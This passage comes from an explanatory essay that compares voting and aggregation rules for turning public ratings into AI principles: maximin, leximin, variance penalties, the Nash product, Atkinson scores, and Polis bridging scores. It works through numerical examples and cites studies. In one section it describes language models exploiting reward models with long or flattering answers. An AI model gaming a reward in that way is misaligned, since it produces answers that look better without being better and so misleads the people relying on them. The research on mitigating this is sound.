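They also disagreed about what people would choose behind the veil. Harsanyi assumed that each person has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone, which makes the option with the highest average the rational choice. In the worked example, Q would offer a 90% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 2, for an average of 7.4, while R would offer a 70% chance of a 5 and a 30% chance of a 9, for an average of 6.2. Rawls held that people behind the veil have no basis for such probabilities. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) added that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin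 as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". He set out to defend the first without relying on the second. If he succeeded, the example of the flight to Chicago does not count against the difference principle.

Moehler (*The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, 2018) argues that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi made a mistake in decision theory. Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's, which adds up everyone's utility, expresses an ideal of impersonality. That reading seems right, and it means that a developer cannot decide whether to prefer Q or R through any calculation about the veil of ignorance.

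Harsanyi still saw a modest role for maximin as a useful approximation in practical work, such as the study of income tax, partly because it does not need detailed comparisons of people's utility.

### What people choose behind a veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested what people choose when they don't know their own position. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and excluded those who failed comprehension questions, leaving 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus. The other three members were bots, although only participants in the fourth study knew this. Some positions in the group came with many more trees than others.

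Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. The assistant would either collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players who already had the densest fields. The researchers randomly assigned participants to choose either before or after they learned their own position.

| Study | Recruited | What differed | Odds ratio for choosing to help the disadvantaged (95% interval) |
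|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Played as a real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. The very large effect in the first study has a wide interval, and the two biggest studies found smaller effects.

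After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new position and asked them to choose again. Some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now had a selfish reason to switch. In the second study, 66% of these people who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the biggest harvest and now had a reason to switch, the corresponding figures were only 29% and 33%. In the fourth and fifth studies, the veil did not make people significantly more likely to stand by their choices.

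Participants also explained their choices. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This counts against the view that people help the worst off only because they fear being among them. But people wrote their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices they made for other reasons.

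The experiments give good evidence that the veil makes people readier to direct help to the disadvantaged. They are weaker evidence about maximin, because participants could choose between only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues mention earlier experiments by Frohlich and others, in which people supported hybrids that guarantee a minimum and then maximise the total. Participants in the newer studies could not choose such a hybrid. The effect also did not appear in the fifth study, which suggests that describing the principles in words affects the result. Each participant chose alone, so the studies did not test any rule for combining several people's ratings.

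### Ties and leximin

Maximin often leaves candidates tied. If the member of bloc C rated R at 4 instead of 5, R and S would both have a minimum of 4. Plain maximin would rank them equally, even though R would be at least as good as S for everyone and four points better for each member of bloc B. Maximin can therefore choose a Pareto-dominated candidate when there is a tie.

Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, removes this defect. Shenoy and Martin describe Rawls's own version, which first maximises the welfare of the worst-off representative person, then breaks ties by the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. Applied to ratings, leximin sorts each candidate's ratings from lowest to highest and compares them place by place. After the change to bloc C's rating, R and S both begin with a 4 followed by six 5s. In eighth place R has a 9 and S has a 5, so R wins.

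The tie-breaker matters more as groups grow. If thousands of people rate divisive principles from 0 to 10, nearly every principle will get at least one 0. Those principles all tie under plain maximin. Leximin first favors the principle with the fewest 0s, meaning the one that the fewest people reject outright.

The economists Peter Hammond (1976) and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977) identified conditions that only leximin meets. In one version, the rule must rank the options for every possible set of ratings, and the order of two options must depend only on how people rate those two. It must treat people alike and prefer an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. It must also meet Hammond's equity condition, which applies when two people disagree about two options and everyone else is indifferent. If one of the two is worse off than the other under both options,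 the rule must side with that person. D'Aspremont and Gevers also derived leximin from a weaker equity condition by assuming that only levels of welfare can be compared between people and requiring that indifferent people have no influence.

Applied repeatedly, Hammond's condition leads to the absolute priority that Harsanyi attacked, even though each application involves a trade-off between only two people. If fractional ratings are allowed, we can start with the candidate that nine evaluators rate at 10 and one rates at 4, then raise the 4 to 4.1 and lower one of the 10s to 5. Under the condition, this is an improvement, because the person at 4.1 is still worse off than the person at 5. Eight more such steps bring the lowest rating to 4.9 and all the others to 5. The rival that everyone rates at 5 is better still. Anyone who thinks that nine people should not lose five points each so that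 one can gain a single point must therefore reject Hammond's condition or one of the other assumptions.

### Another rule called maximin

Voting theorists use "maximin" for another rule, also known as the Simpson–Kramer rule, which uses rankings instead of ratings. It selects the candidate with the most support in its worst head-to-head vote.

| Candidate | Votes against P | Votes against Q | Votes against R | Votes against S | Worst result | Lowest rating |
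|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | – | 6 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 4 |

The middle columns show how many evaluators prefer each row's candidate to its rival. The six members of bloc A rate R and S equally, so only four evaluators prefer one to the other.

The Simpson–Kramer rule elects P, whose worst result is 6 out of 10, while the rule based on ratings adopts R. When nobody is indifferent between candidates, a Condorcet winner's worst result is above half and every rival's is below half, so the Simpson–Kramer rule always elects the Condorcet winner. The rule extends majority voting to cases where majority preferences form a cycle, and it gives no special protection to an unhappy minority. A developer who reports using "maximin" should therefore say whether the minimum is taken over people or over rival candidates.

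### When one evaluator decides

Maximin over ratings depends heavily on individual evaluators. If the member of bloc C leaves the group, the minimum for Q rises from 2 to 8, and maximin selects Q instead of R. Her participation therefore leaves each member of bloc A with an option they rate three points lower. With or without her, the average selects Q and P has a majority.

A member of bloc A can also change the result. If one of them rates R and S at 0, both fall behind Q, whose minimum is 2. If the same person also rates Q at 0, P wins with a minimum of 1. One evaluator who exaggerates can therefore use a rule designed to protect minorities to impose the candidate that bloc B likes least. If a member of bloc B responded by rating P at 0, all four candidates would tie at 0 and leximin would select R again. Every voting rule gives somebody a reason to misreport, but few give one person out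 of ten this much influence.

Careless ratings do similar damage. Suppose each of 100 evaluators has a 2% chance of giving a candidate a 0 by mistake, perhaps by reading the scale backwards, and that mistakes are independent. Each candidate then has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of receiving at least one such 0. There is a 57% chance that all four candidates receive one, in which case maximin cannot distinguish between them. If everyone's honest rating is 8, these mistakes lower the average by only 0.16 points.

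The problem gets worse if some candidates get more ratings than others, as often happens in online consultations. At the same 2% error rate, a candidate with 20 ratings has a 33% chance of at least one careless 0, and one with 200 ratings has a 98% chance. Maximin would then favour candidates that few people have rated.

The 2% is invented, but real annotators do contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at cases in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. On 100-point scales, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM and 240 of 673 from PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for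 help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, then gave 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

Screening people in advance would probably not prevent inconsistent ratings, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Such ratings also affect other rules. Removing the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But maximin is more exposed, because a single stray rating can set the minimum, while a majority or an average can absorb a few. The PluriHarms comparison covers only seven pairs of prompts and concerns harm, so it cannot show how often people would carelessly rate a draft principle 0.

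### Intolerant objections

Some low ratings are sincere and stable but still should not decide the outcome. Suppose that under one candidate rule, a chatbot gives same-sex couples the same relationship advice as anyone else. Ninety-nine evaluators rate the rule at 9, and one rates it at 0 because he thinks such couples should not exist. All 100 give a 3 to a rival rule under which the chatbot refuses to give anyone relationship advice. Maximin selects the rival, so everyone loses the advice because of one evaluator's prejudice.

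A gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality might give the same 0 because he fears that records of such conversations could expose him. His objection deserves an answer, and perhaps a change to the principle. Maximin treats the two objections alike because it uses only the score.

Rawls's own theory avoids this problem because equal liberties take priority over the difference principle. *A Theory of Justice* also holds that someone who enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment. The problem arises when a developer adopts maximin without the rest of the theory.

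### Softer minimums and prior limits

A trimmed minimum discards a fixed number of each candidate's lowest ratings and takes the minimum of the rest. If the developer discards the lowest five of 100 ratings, careless 0s determine the minimum only when there are at least six of them. At a 2% error rate, trimming reduces the chance that careless 0s determine the minimum from 87% to about 1.5%. A low quantile, such as the highest rating that at least 95% of evaluators meet or exceed, is equivalent.

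Trimming the lowest ratings weakens maximin's protection of small minorities. In the worked example, discarding each candidate's lowest rating removes bloc C's 2 for Q, and Q wins with a trimmed minimum of 8. This corrects the result if the 2 was a mistake, but if Q would seriously harm the person who gave it, trimming removes the protection that was the reason for using maximin. Trimming can't distinguish between these cases. Averaging the two lowest ratings is a compromise, and it leaves Q and R tied at 5. Some projects instead use the lowest level of support among groups, which reduces the influence of any one person's rating but requires someone to define the groups.

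The power mean, which Armstrong and Mattei (2026) study in *Optimal Voting*, allows a gradual move from the average towards the minimum. It is W = (Σ uᵢᵖ / n)^(1/p), where uᵢ is person i's utility and n is the number of people. W is the ordinary average when p is 1 and approaches the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. With ratings in place of utilities, Q still wins the worked example at p = −1, by 6.15 to 5.77, but R wins at p = −2, by 5.62 to 5.06. A moderate value of p avoids giving the worst off absolute priority, since large enough gains for others can outweigh a small loss to them. However, a single careless 0 still reduces the whole score to 0 whenever p is zero or negative.

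A developer could exclude in advance any candidate that violates basic rights, as one might to restrain a hostile majority. This also follows Rawls in putting liberties first. It would stop a candidate that singled out same-sex couples for worse treatment, but not the rule that refuses advice to everyone, which treats all couples alike and still wins because of one intolerant rating. To prevent that, the developer would have to ask evaluators for their reasons and disregard some of them, which would give the developer considerable power over the result.

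A less drastic precaution is to question the people whose ratings decide the outcome. In the worked example, the developer could ask the member of bloc C whether she meant to give Q a 2, and why. The developer could then correct a mistaken rating without discarding anyone's considered objection, although people who had exaggerated could repeat the exaggeration.

### Counting last places

A developer who has only rankings cannot calculate a minimum rating, so they need a rule that works with rankings instead. Armstrong and Mattei compare positional scoring rules, such as plurality and the Borda count, which give a candidate points according to its place in each person's ranking. They prove that, for a large number of voters, the veto rule is the best of these rules at making the lowest utility as high as possible on average. It gives a candidate one point from each person who doesn't rank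 it last, so the candidate with the fewest last places wins.

The proof relies on the observation that, in a large group, the person who gets the least from a candidate is almost always someone who ranked it last. The more people rank it last, the more likely it is that one of them finds it terrible.

The theorem assumes that nobody rates two candidates equally and that every utility is an independent random draw from the same distribution. Candidates then differ only by chance, and voters don't form blocs. Armstrong and Mattei call independence between voters "an assumption quite misaligned with reality". In simulations where people with similar positions have similar preferences, they find that the best scores can differ greatly from those in their formulas. Veto's advantage over any other scoring rule is also small in absolute terms, because it shrinks quickly as the number of voters grows.

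The worked example violates both assumptions. Bloc B ranks P last and bloc C ranks Q last, but the six members of bloc A rate R and S equally. If all six rank S last, R wins with no last-place votes, as it does under maximin. If three rank R last and three rank S last, Q wins with one last-place vote.

The veto rule is much less sensitive to careless rankings than a minimum is, since one mistaken last place among 100 is only one vote. But it rewards near-copies. If someone adds P′, the near-copy of P, the members of bloc B may split their last places between the two, and each will appear to have fewer opponents than P had alone.

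## What does a consensus score that penalises disagreement reward?

Unlike majority rule and maximin, a consensus score uses the size of every rating. The usual form is m(x) − λv(x), the mean rating minus λ times the variance. Another form subtracts λ times the standard deviation instead. With λ = 1, disagreement lowers Q's score by 3.24 points under the variance form and 1.8 under the standard deviation form.

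Suppose everyone rates one draft principle at 6, while half the group rates another at 10 and half rates it at 2. Both average 6, but the second has a variance of 16, so any penalty for variance puts the first ahead. That seems right for a standard that everybody has to share.

### The case for subtracting variance

The penalty follows approximately from the idea that an extra point of support matters more when it comes from someone who dislikes a candidate than from someone who already likes it. To express this idea, one averages g(uᵢ) instead of the ratings uᵢ, where g is a concave function that rises with the rating, but more and more slowly.

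Near the mean m, a quadratic approximates the curve:

g(uᵢ) ≈ g(m) + g′(m)(uᵢ − m) + ½g″(m)(uᵢ − m)²

Here g′ is the slope of the curve and g″ is the rate at which the slope changes, which is negative because the curve flattens. Averaging over all evaluators removes the middle term, since distances above and below the mean cancel out, and turns the squared distances into the variance. The average is therefore about g(m) + ½g″(m)v. To convert it back into rating points, one looks for the rating e that would give the same average if everyone gave it. To the same degree of approximation,

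e ≈ m − λv, with λ = −g″(m) / 2g′(m).

So λ measures how sharply the curve bends. If g is the logarithm, λ is 1/(2m), or about 0.07 for a candidate with Q's mean of 7.4. λ stays the same at every mean only if g is an exponential curve, −e^(−2λu). With λ = 1, moving someone from 5 to 6 on that curve is worth about 7.4 times as much as moving someone from 6 to 7. On a ten-point scale, a λ of 1 therefore gives very strong priority to low ratings, though it may look like a neutral default.

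*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the same exponential curve from a different problem, a reward model whose scores may be wrong. It imagines an adversary who makes low scores more probable but incurs a penalty for straying from the original estimates. The worst-case score is then −β ln(mean of e^(−r/β)), where r is a possible score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Its series expansion begins with the mean minus variance/(2β), so λ corresponds to 1/(2β). The full expression approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches 0.

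The mean minus the variance can fall below the lowest score, which the full expression never does. In an example from Hahami and colleagues, eight reward models score an answer highly and two score it low. With a strong enough penalty, the answer's combined score is lower than any of the ten. Likewise, R has a penalised score of 2.84 although nobody rates it below 5. With λ = 1, the full expression gives R 5.18, S 4.75, Q 3.15 and P 1.60, so R wins, as it does under maximin. S wins under the mean minus the variance only because that approximation breaks down when ratings are far from their mean.

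### When more support lowers the score

S should not be able to beat R, which Pareto-dominates it, and yet S wins by 4.81 to 2.84.

To see why, suppose evaluator i raises a rating by a small amount d. The mean rises by d/n, and the variance changes by about 2(uᵢ − m)d/n. The score changes by

(d/n) × [1 − 2λ(uᵢ − m)].

This is positive only if the rating exceeds the mean by less than 1/(2λ). With λ = 1, if someone's rating is already more than half a point above the mean, raising it makes the candidate less likely to win.

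Suppose everyone rates a candidate at 5, which gives it a score of 5. The three members of bloc B then raise their ratings while everyone else's stay at 5. The score rises slightly until bloc B's ratings reach about 5.7, then falls, returning to 5 when they reach about 6.4 and dropping to 2.84 when they reach 9, even though nobody is worse off.

Under most rules, people who misreport their preferences exaggerate in the direction of what they want, but this score can reward them for doing the opposite. If the members of bloc B rate R, their favourite, at 6 instead of 9, its score rises to 5.09 and it beats S. One member could also block S by rating it 10 instead of 5, which cuts its score to 2.96 and lets Q win with 4.16.

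Penalising only ratings below the mean, since a high rating is no cause for concern, partly fixes the problem. R then wins in the worked example with λ = 1, but high ratings from some people still raise the mean, which makes everyone else's shortfall larger. If five people rate a candidate at 10 and five rate it at 0, it scores −7.5 under the modified rule, which is lower than the 0 scored by a candidate that all ten people rate at 0.

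### Choosing λ

With the variance form, Q wins when λ is below about 0.79 and S wins above that. P and R never win, because Q has a higher mean and a lower variance than either. So no value of λ makes this score agree with majority rule or with maximin in the worked example.

The threshold also depends on the rating scale, which is why halving every rating switched the winner from S to Q earlier. If the survey records the same opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, S wins only if λ exceeds about 7.9.

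The standard deviation form removes this problem, because rescaling the ratings changes the standard deviation and the mean by the same factor. S overtakes Q when λ reaches about 1.67, whatever the scale. However, raising one person's rating still lowers the score if that rating is more than 1/λ standard deviations above the mean. In a group of n people, a rating can be as much as √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, which happens when everyone else agrees on a lower rating. Raising a rating is therefore certain never to lower the score only if λ is at most 1/√(n − 1), which is about 0.33 for ten evaluators and 0.03 for a thousand.

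The variance form also has a safe range for λ. On a scale from 0 to 10, no rating can be more than ten points above the mean, so if λ is 0.05 or less, raising a rating never lowers the score, whatever the size of the group. But the penalty is then so small that even the most divisive candidate possible, with half the ratings at 0 and half at 10, would lose at most 1.25 points.

### Penalties that never prefer a dominated candidate

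A developer can discourage lopsided support by using the Nash product instead of variance. The Nash product, which John Nash proposed for bargaining between two people, multiplies the ratings together. For a given total, the product is largest when the ratings are equal, so it discourages inequality without a separate measure of it. Raising a rating never lowers the product, and as long as all ratings are above 0, a Pareto-dominated candidate can't have the highest product.

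In the worked example, Q's product is 8⁹ × 2, or about 268 million, compared with about 57 million for R. Taking the tenth root returns each product to the rating scale, giving 6.96 for Q and 5.96 for R. If one evaluator's ratings were all half as large, every product would halve and Q would still win.

The choice of zero does affect the Nash product. Suppose people would be just as happy with no principle as with one they rate at 2, and the developer multiplies their gains above 2. Bloc C gains nothing from Q, so Q's product is 0. P is ruled out because it leaves bloc B below 2, so R wins. A developer who multiplies raw ratings instead assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that having no principle would be as bad as having one rated 0.

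The Atkinson family, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, lets the developer choose how much inequality counts. It is the power mean from the discussion of softer minimums, with p replaced by 1 − ε, where ε is the degree of inequality aversion. At ε = 1 the formula becomes the nth root of the Nash product. In the worked example, the winner changes from Q to R at an ε of about 2.4.

| Score | P | Q | R | S | Winner |
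|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus variance | −11.04 | 4.16 | 2.84 | 4.81 | S |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 2.40 | 5.60 | 4.37 | 4.60 | Q |
| Full exponential expression, λ = 1 | 1.60 | 3.15 | 5.18 | 4.75 | R |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 (Nash product) | 4.44 | 6.96 | 5.96 | 4.89 | Q |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 2.54 | 6.15 | 5.77 | 4.88 | Q |
| Atkinson, ε = 3 | 1.78 | 5.06 | 5.62 | 4.87 | R |

S scores below R, as it should, in all three Atkinson rows and under the full exponential expression. With the standard deviation, Q scores highest, but S still ranks above R.

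The Atkinson formula also gives the same winner if every rating doubles. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) questions whether that is always desirable. Hospitals normally put the sickest patients first, but when ventilators are scarce in an emergency, they favour the patients most likely to survive. The paper therefore studies criteria that are close to the average when overall welfare is low and move towards the minimum as it rises. Its simplest example measures welfare from 0 to 1 and uses the score mean / (1 + mean − minimum). With our ratings divided by ten to fit that scale, R wins with 0.55 against Q's 0.48.

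The variance penalty likewise counts for more when all ratings are higher. But Echenique and colleagues apply their formula to chances of survival, where the absolute level is meaningful. Survey ratings may be higher only because the scale runs to 100.

### Disagreement and measurement error

Variance can also describe uncertainty about a measurement, which gives a different argument for subtracting it. If the ten evaluators are a random sample of a large population, their average for Q only estimates the population's average, with a standard error of about 0.6 points. A thousand evaluators with the same mix of opinions would reduce the standard error to about 0.06, but the variance of their ratings would stay at about 3.24.

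A developer worried about a small sample should therefore subtract a multiple of the standard error instead. The formula m − λv looks the same in work on measurement error and on divided opinion, so it is easy to apply evidence from one to the other.

Most of the AI research on variance penalties concerns measurement error. A language model trained against a reward model tends to find and exploit that model's mistakes, for example by writing long or flattering answers that score well without being better. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, proposed training several reward models and combining their scores, so that one model's mistake would do less damage. They compared three ways of doing this:

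- taking the average score
- taking the lowest score
- taking the average minus λ times the variance between the models

These are the average, maximin and the consensus score, with reward models in place of people. Suppose that four of five reward models give a flattering answer a 9, the fifth gives it a 2, and all five give a plain answer a 6. The flattering answer has the higher average, 7.6 to 6. It loses under the other two rules, where the plain answer still scores 6, because its lowest score is 2 and its penalised score is −0.24 at λ = 1. Caution makes sense here because all five models are estimating the same thing, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong.

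Hahami and colleagues report that the cautious rules reduced this kind of exploitation in work by Coste and colleagues and in a later study by Eisenstein and colleagues. The later study also found that reward models can share the same faults. When they do, they agree on a bad answer, and the low variance doesn't reveal the problem. Taking the lowest score could do worse than averaging if the ensemble was small or its members were too similar. Variance is also hard to estimate from so few models. With five, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance.

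We can infer little about how the variance penalty would work on people from its success in ensembles. Hahami and colleagues take that success as a sign that the scores from real ensembles are fairly symmetrical and cluster around one value. Ratings of a contested principle may well form two clusters, as P's do, and the penalty performs worst on ratings like these.

Later researchers looked for ways to handle a reward model's uncertainty that were more direct or used fewer computing resources. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticises ensembles for using extra memory and computing power, and examines how to estimate the uncertainty of a single existing reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes several alternatives, including lower confidence bounds, which replace an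 estimated score with a value that the true score probably exceeds. Ensembles remain the most common approach, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that output uncertainty estimates.

The variance penalty is also still in use. *DGPO* (2026), a method for training models on mathematical reasoning, has the model estimate how likely a solution is to address the question asked, then lowers the solution's score by the variance of that estimate, which does not measure disagreement between people.

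### Predicting where people will disagree

Some reward models are designed to represent disagreement between people by predicting both an average score and a variance for each answer. *RewardUQ* classifies that variance as noise in the judgements, but much of it seems to reflect real differences in what people want.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two collections of human judgements in *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000, each judged by three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where people had only slight preferences.

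The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to find the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous requests were a factor in about a fifth of cases in each, and errors, including invented facts, in only 14% and 24%. These percentages are rough, because the samples were small and the researchers' own labels agreed only moderately well, but they suggest that disagreement is not mostly carelessness. A variance penalty on such ratings would often lower an answer's score because some people like more detail than others.

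Standard reward models favoured one answer about as firmly when people were divided as when they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's judgement, not just the majority's. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and tested whether these could identify the divisive pairs. They measured the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that people agreed on, so guessing scores 0.5.

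| Reward model | Finds divisive pairs (MultiPref / HelpSteer2) | Predicts the preferred answer (MultiPref / HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on majority labels | 0.458 / 0.482 | 66.3% / 68.3% |
| Mean and variance | 0.615 / 0.582 | 66.4% / 68.4% |
| Predicts the share of each score from 1 to 5 | – / 0.648 | – / 65.9% |

The mean-and-variance models recognised disagreement better without getting worse at predicting preferences. But their scores of 0.615 and 0.582 are modest, so a developer who relied on these models to find divisive pairs would miss many of them and flag many harmless ones.

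These models predict the preferred answer by comparing the means alone. They use λ to find disagreement, by calculating |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B) for answers A and B. A low value suggests that people will be divided. Zhang and colleagues propose removing such pairs from training or handling them separately.

They also tried the idea on WildBench, a benchmark on which one language model grades the answers of others. They used the model that predicts the share of each score to pick the 50 most divisive prompts. In 21 of these, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and in all 21 the grader rated the answer that complied above the one that refused.

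Using variance as a warning in this way seems much better than subtracting it. In the worked example, R's variance would lead the developer to ask why bloc B likes R so much more than the others do, but it would not make S the winner.

### Giving every evaluator the same variance

Variance normalisation rescales each evaluator's ratings so that all evaluators' ratings have the same variance across the candidates. It then averages the rescaled ratings for each candidate, with no penalty for disagreement. The variance penalty, despite its similar name, depends on how much different evaluators' ratings of a single candidate vary.

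*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively defends this as the best way to give everyone an "equal say". The article is mainly about comparing moral theories when a person is unsure which one is true, but it treats comparing different people's utilities as formally the same problem.

The more familiar alternative is to treat everyone's best options as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad, as in a survey where everyone uses the whole scale from 0 to 10. According to the article, this gives too much influence to views that put almost everything at one extreme or the other. In its example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer is at her door, and she could save her family by lying. If the worst options under both theories count as equally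 bad, a lie is as bad as ten billion lives of agony, and her 1% confidence in the absolutist theory is enough to rule out lying. Equalising variance reduces that theory's influence, because a theory that sorts everything into two extreme groups has a very large variance.

In the worked example, Q still wins narrowly after normalisation, averaging 0.37 standard deviations above the evaluators' own means, against 0.35 for P. Normalisation shrinks bloc B's ratings the most, because they run from 1 to 9, so the bloc's strong objection to P counts for less. It expands bloc C's ratings, which run only from 2 to 5. This is fair if the member of bloc C avoids extreme ratings even when she feels strongly, but it exaggerates her preferences if she doesn't much mind which principle wins.

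The article's preferred method is to equalise variance across all the decisions a person might face, which would let some decisions matter more to her than others. The article acknowledges that this is much harder to apply in practice than normalising within each decision separately. The easier method can produce cycles, however, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* objects that equalising the variance of people's preferences could put a very powerful AI under the control of one unusual person. In its example, Bob wants exactly one outcome and regards every other outcome as equally worthless. His preferences barely vary because he rates almost everything the same, while most people's vary a great deal because they would find many options nearly ideal and many terrible. Equalising the variance therefore magnifies Bob's single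 preference enormously, and he outvotes billions of people even if they think his outcome is the worst possible.

The effect grows with the number of options. With N options, Bob's favourite is N/√(N − 1) standard deviations above all the others. For someone who spreads their ratings evenly over a long list, the best and worst options are only about 3.5 standard deviations apart. With 10,001 options, Bob's favourite leads by about 100 standard deviations, enough to outvote 28 such people who all put it last. According to the essay, the problem does not arise for a person weighing moral theories, who considers far fewer options.

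The problem would hardly arise with four draft principles either, where Bob's lead would be only 2.3. But in a consultation with 400 statements, his lead would be about 20, enough to outvote five people. Participants could take advantage of this without sharing Bob's strange preferences, by giving one statement a 10 and all the others a 0.

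## Which rules have public-input projects for AI used?

The best-known public consultations on AI have each produced a list of principles. Participants write or rate many candidate principles, a formula ranks them, and staff or language models edit the top-ranked ones into a policy. Some projects average people's ratings. Others measure agreement within each group, then multiply the groups' figures or take the lowest. None subtracted a penalty for variance.

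### Average ratings

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared this document with the views of about 1,000 people surveyed in 19 countries. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

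OpenAI did not publish a formula for turning these gaps into changes. A reasoning model proposed amendments and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments by hand. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, the public supplied evidence and the company kept the authority to decide. Nobody asked the participants whether they approved of the final proposals.

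In January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a formula and released a dataset of grading criteria from the same survey. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria for a good response, from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. After cleaning, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

The full version of the dataset gives each criterion a weight of

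w = r̄ × n^(1/4),

where r̄ is its average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest achievable score. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the weight rises slowly. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. Participants did not see one another's additions, so a criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10 also has a weight of 10. The average can hide disagreement too. If eight people rate a criterion at 10 and eight rate it at −10, its weight is 0, the same as if nobody cared about it.

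The core version is a short list of criteria for each prompt. A language model, with human review, rewrites every criterion as something to do and merges duplicates, adjusting their scores. It then selects up to four mutually compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. About 95% of prompts have four, and the others have two or three. A response's score is the share of these criteria it satisfies.

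Because the criteria in the core list must be compatible, the list leaves out much of the disagreement. If "take a clear position" averages 6.1 and "give both sides equal space" averages 6.0, only one can be included, and a reader who sees only that list won't know how close the result was. One real prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include Islamic context, while others wanted no religious or moral commentary unless the user asked for it. The core list contains neither criterion. It does include a criterion that the chatbot mention gender equality, although some participants wanted the answer to cover only economic advantages. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants, because it favours the strongest signals in the data.

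They tested both versions on new responses to 140 of the prompts. Of the 982 raters, 685 had taken the original survey and 297 were new. When two responses had different scores, raters preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed better with the raters' combined ranking for each prompt. The full version put 75% of pairs in the same order as that ranking and the core version 76%, compared with 61% and 58% on the original responses.

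The combined ranking averages each response's position across raters, which amounts to a Borda count, so the test compares one kind of average with another. It gives reasonable evidence that the criteria capture what participants tend to like, but a response that a minority found unacceptable could still score well on both measures.

### Multiplying the support of opposing groups

Polis is an online platform where participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. It groups participants by their votes, without using their age, party or other characteristics. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which people's votes differ most and places each person as a point on a two-dimensional map. K-means clustering then divides the map into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each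 centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Polis then ranks statements by what it calls group-informed consensus. For a statement s, the score is

G(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s),

the product, over all groups g, of the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with s. If any group entirely refuses to agree, the score is 0. It is a bridging score, because a statement does well only if people who usually vote differently all support it.

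Those probabilities are hard to estimate for statements with few votes, so analysts may smooth them. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) uses (a + 1) / (a + d + 2) for Polis data, where a and d are the numbers of people in a group who agree and disagree. This adds one imaginary vote on each side. If a group's only vote on a statement is in favour, the estimated support is 67% instead of 100%. If 90 people agree and 10 disagree, the estimate only falls from 90% to 89%.

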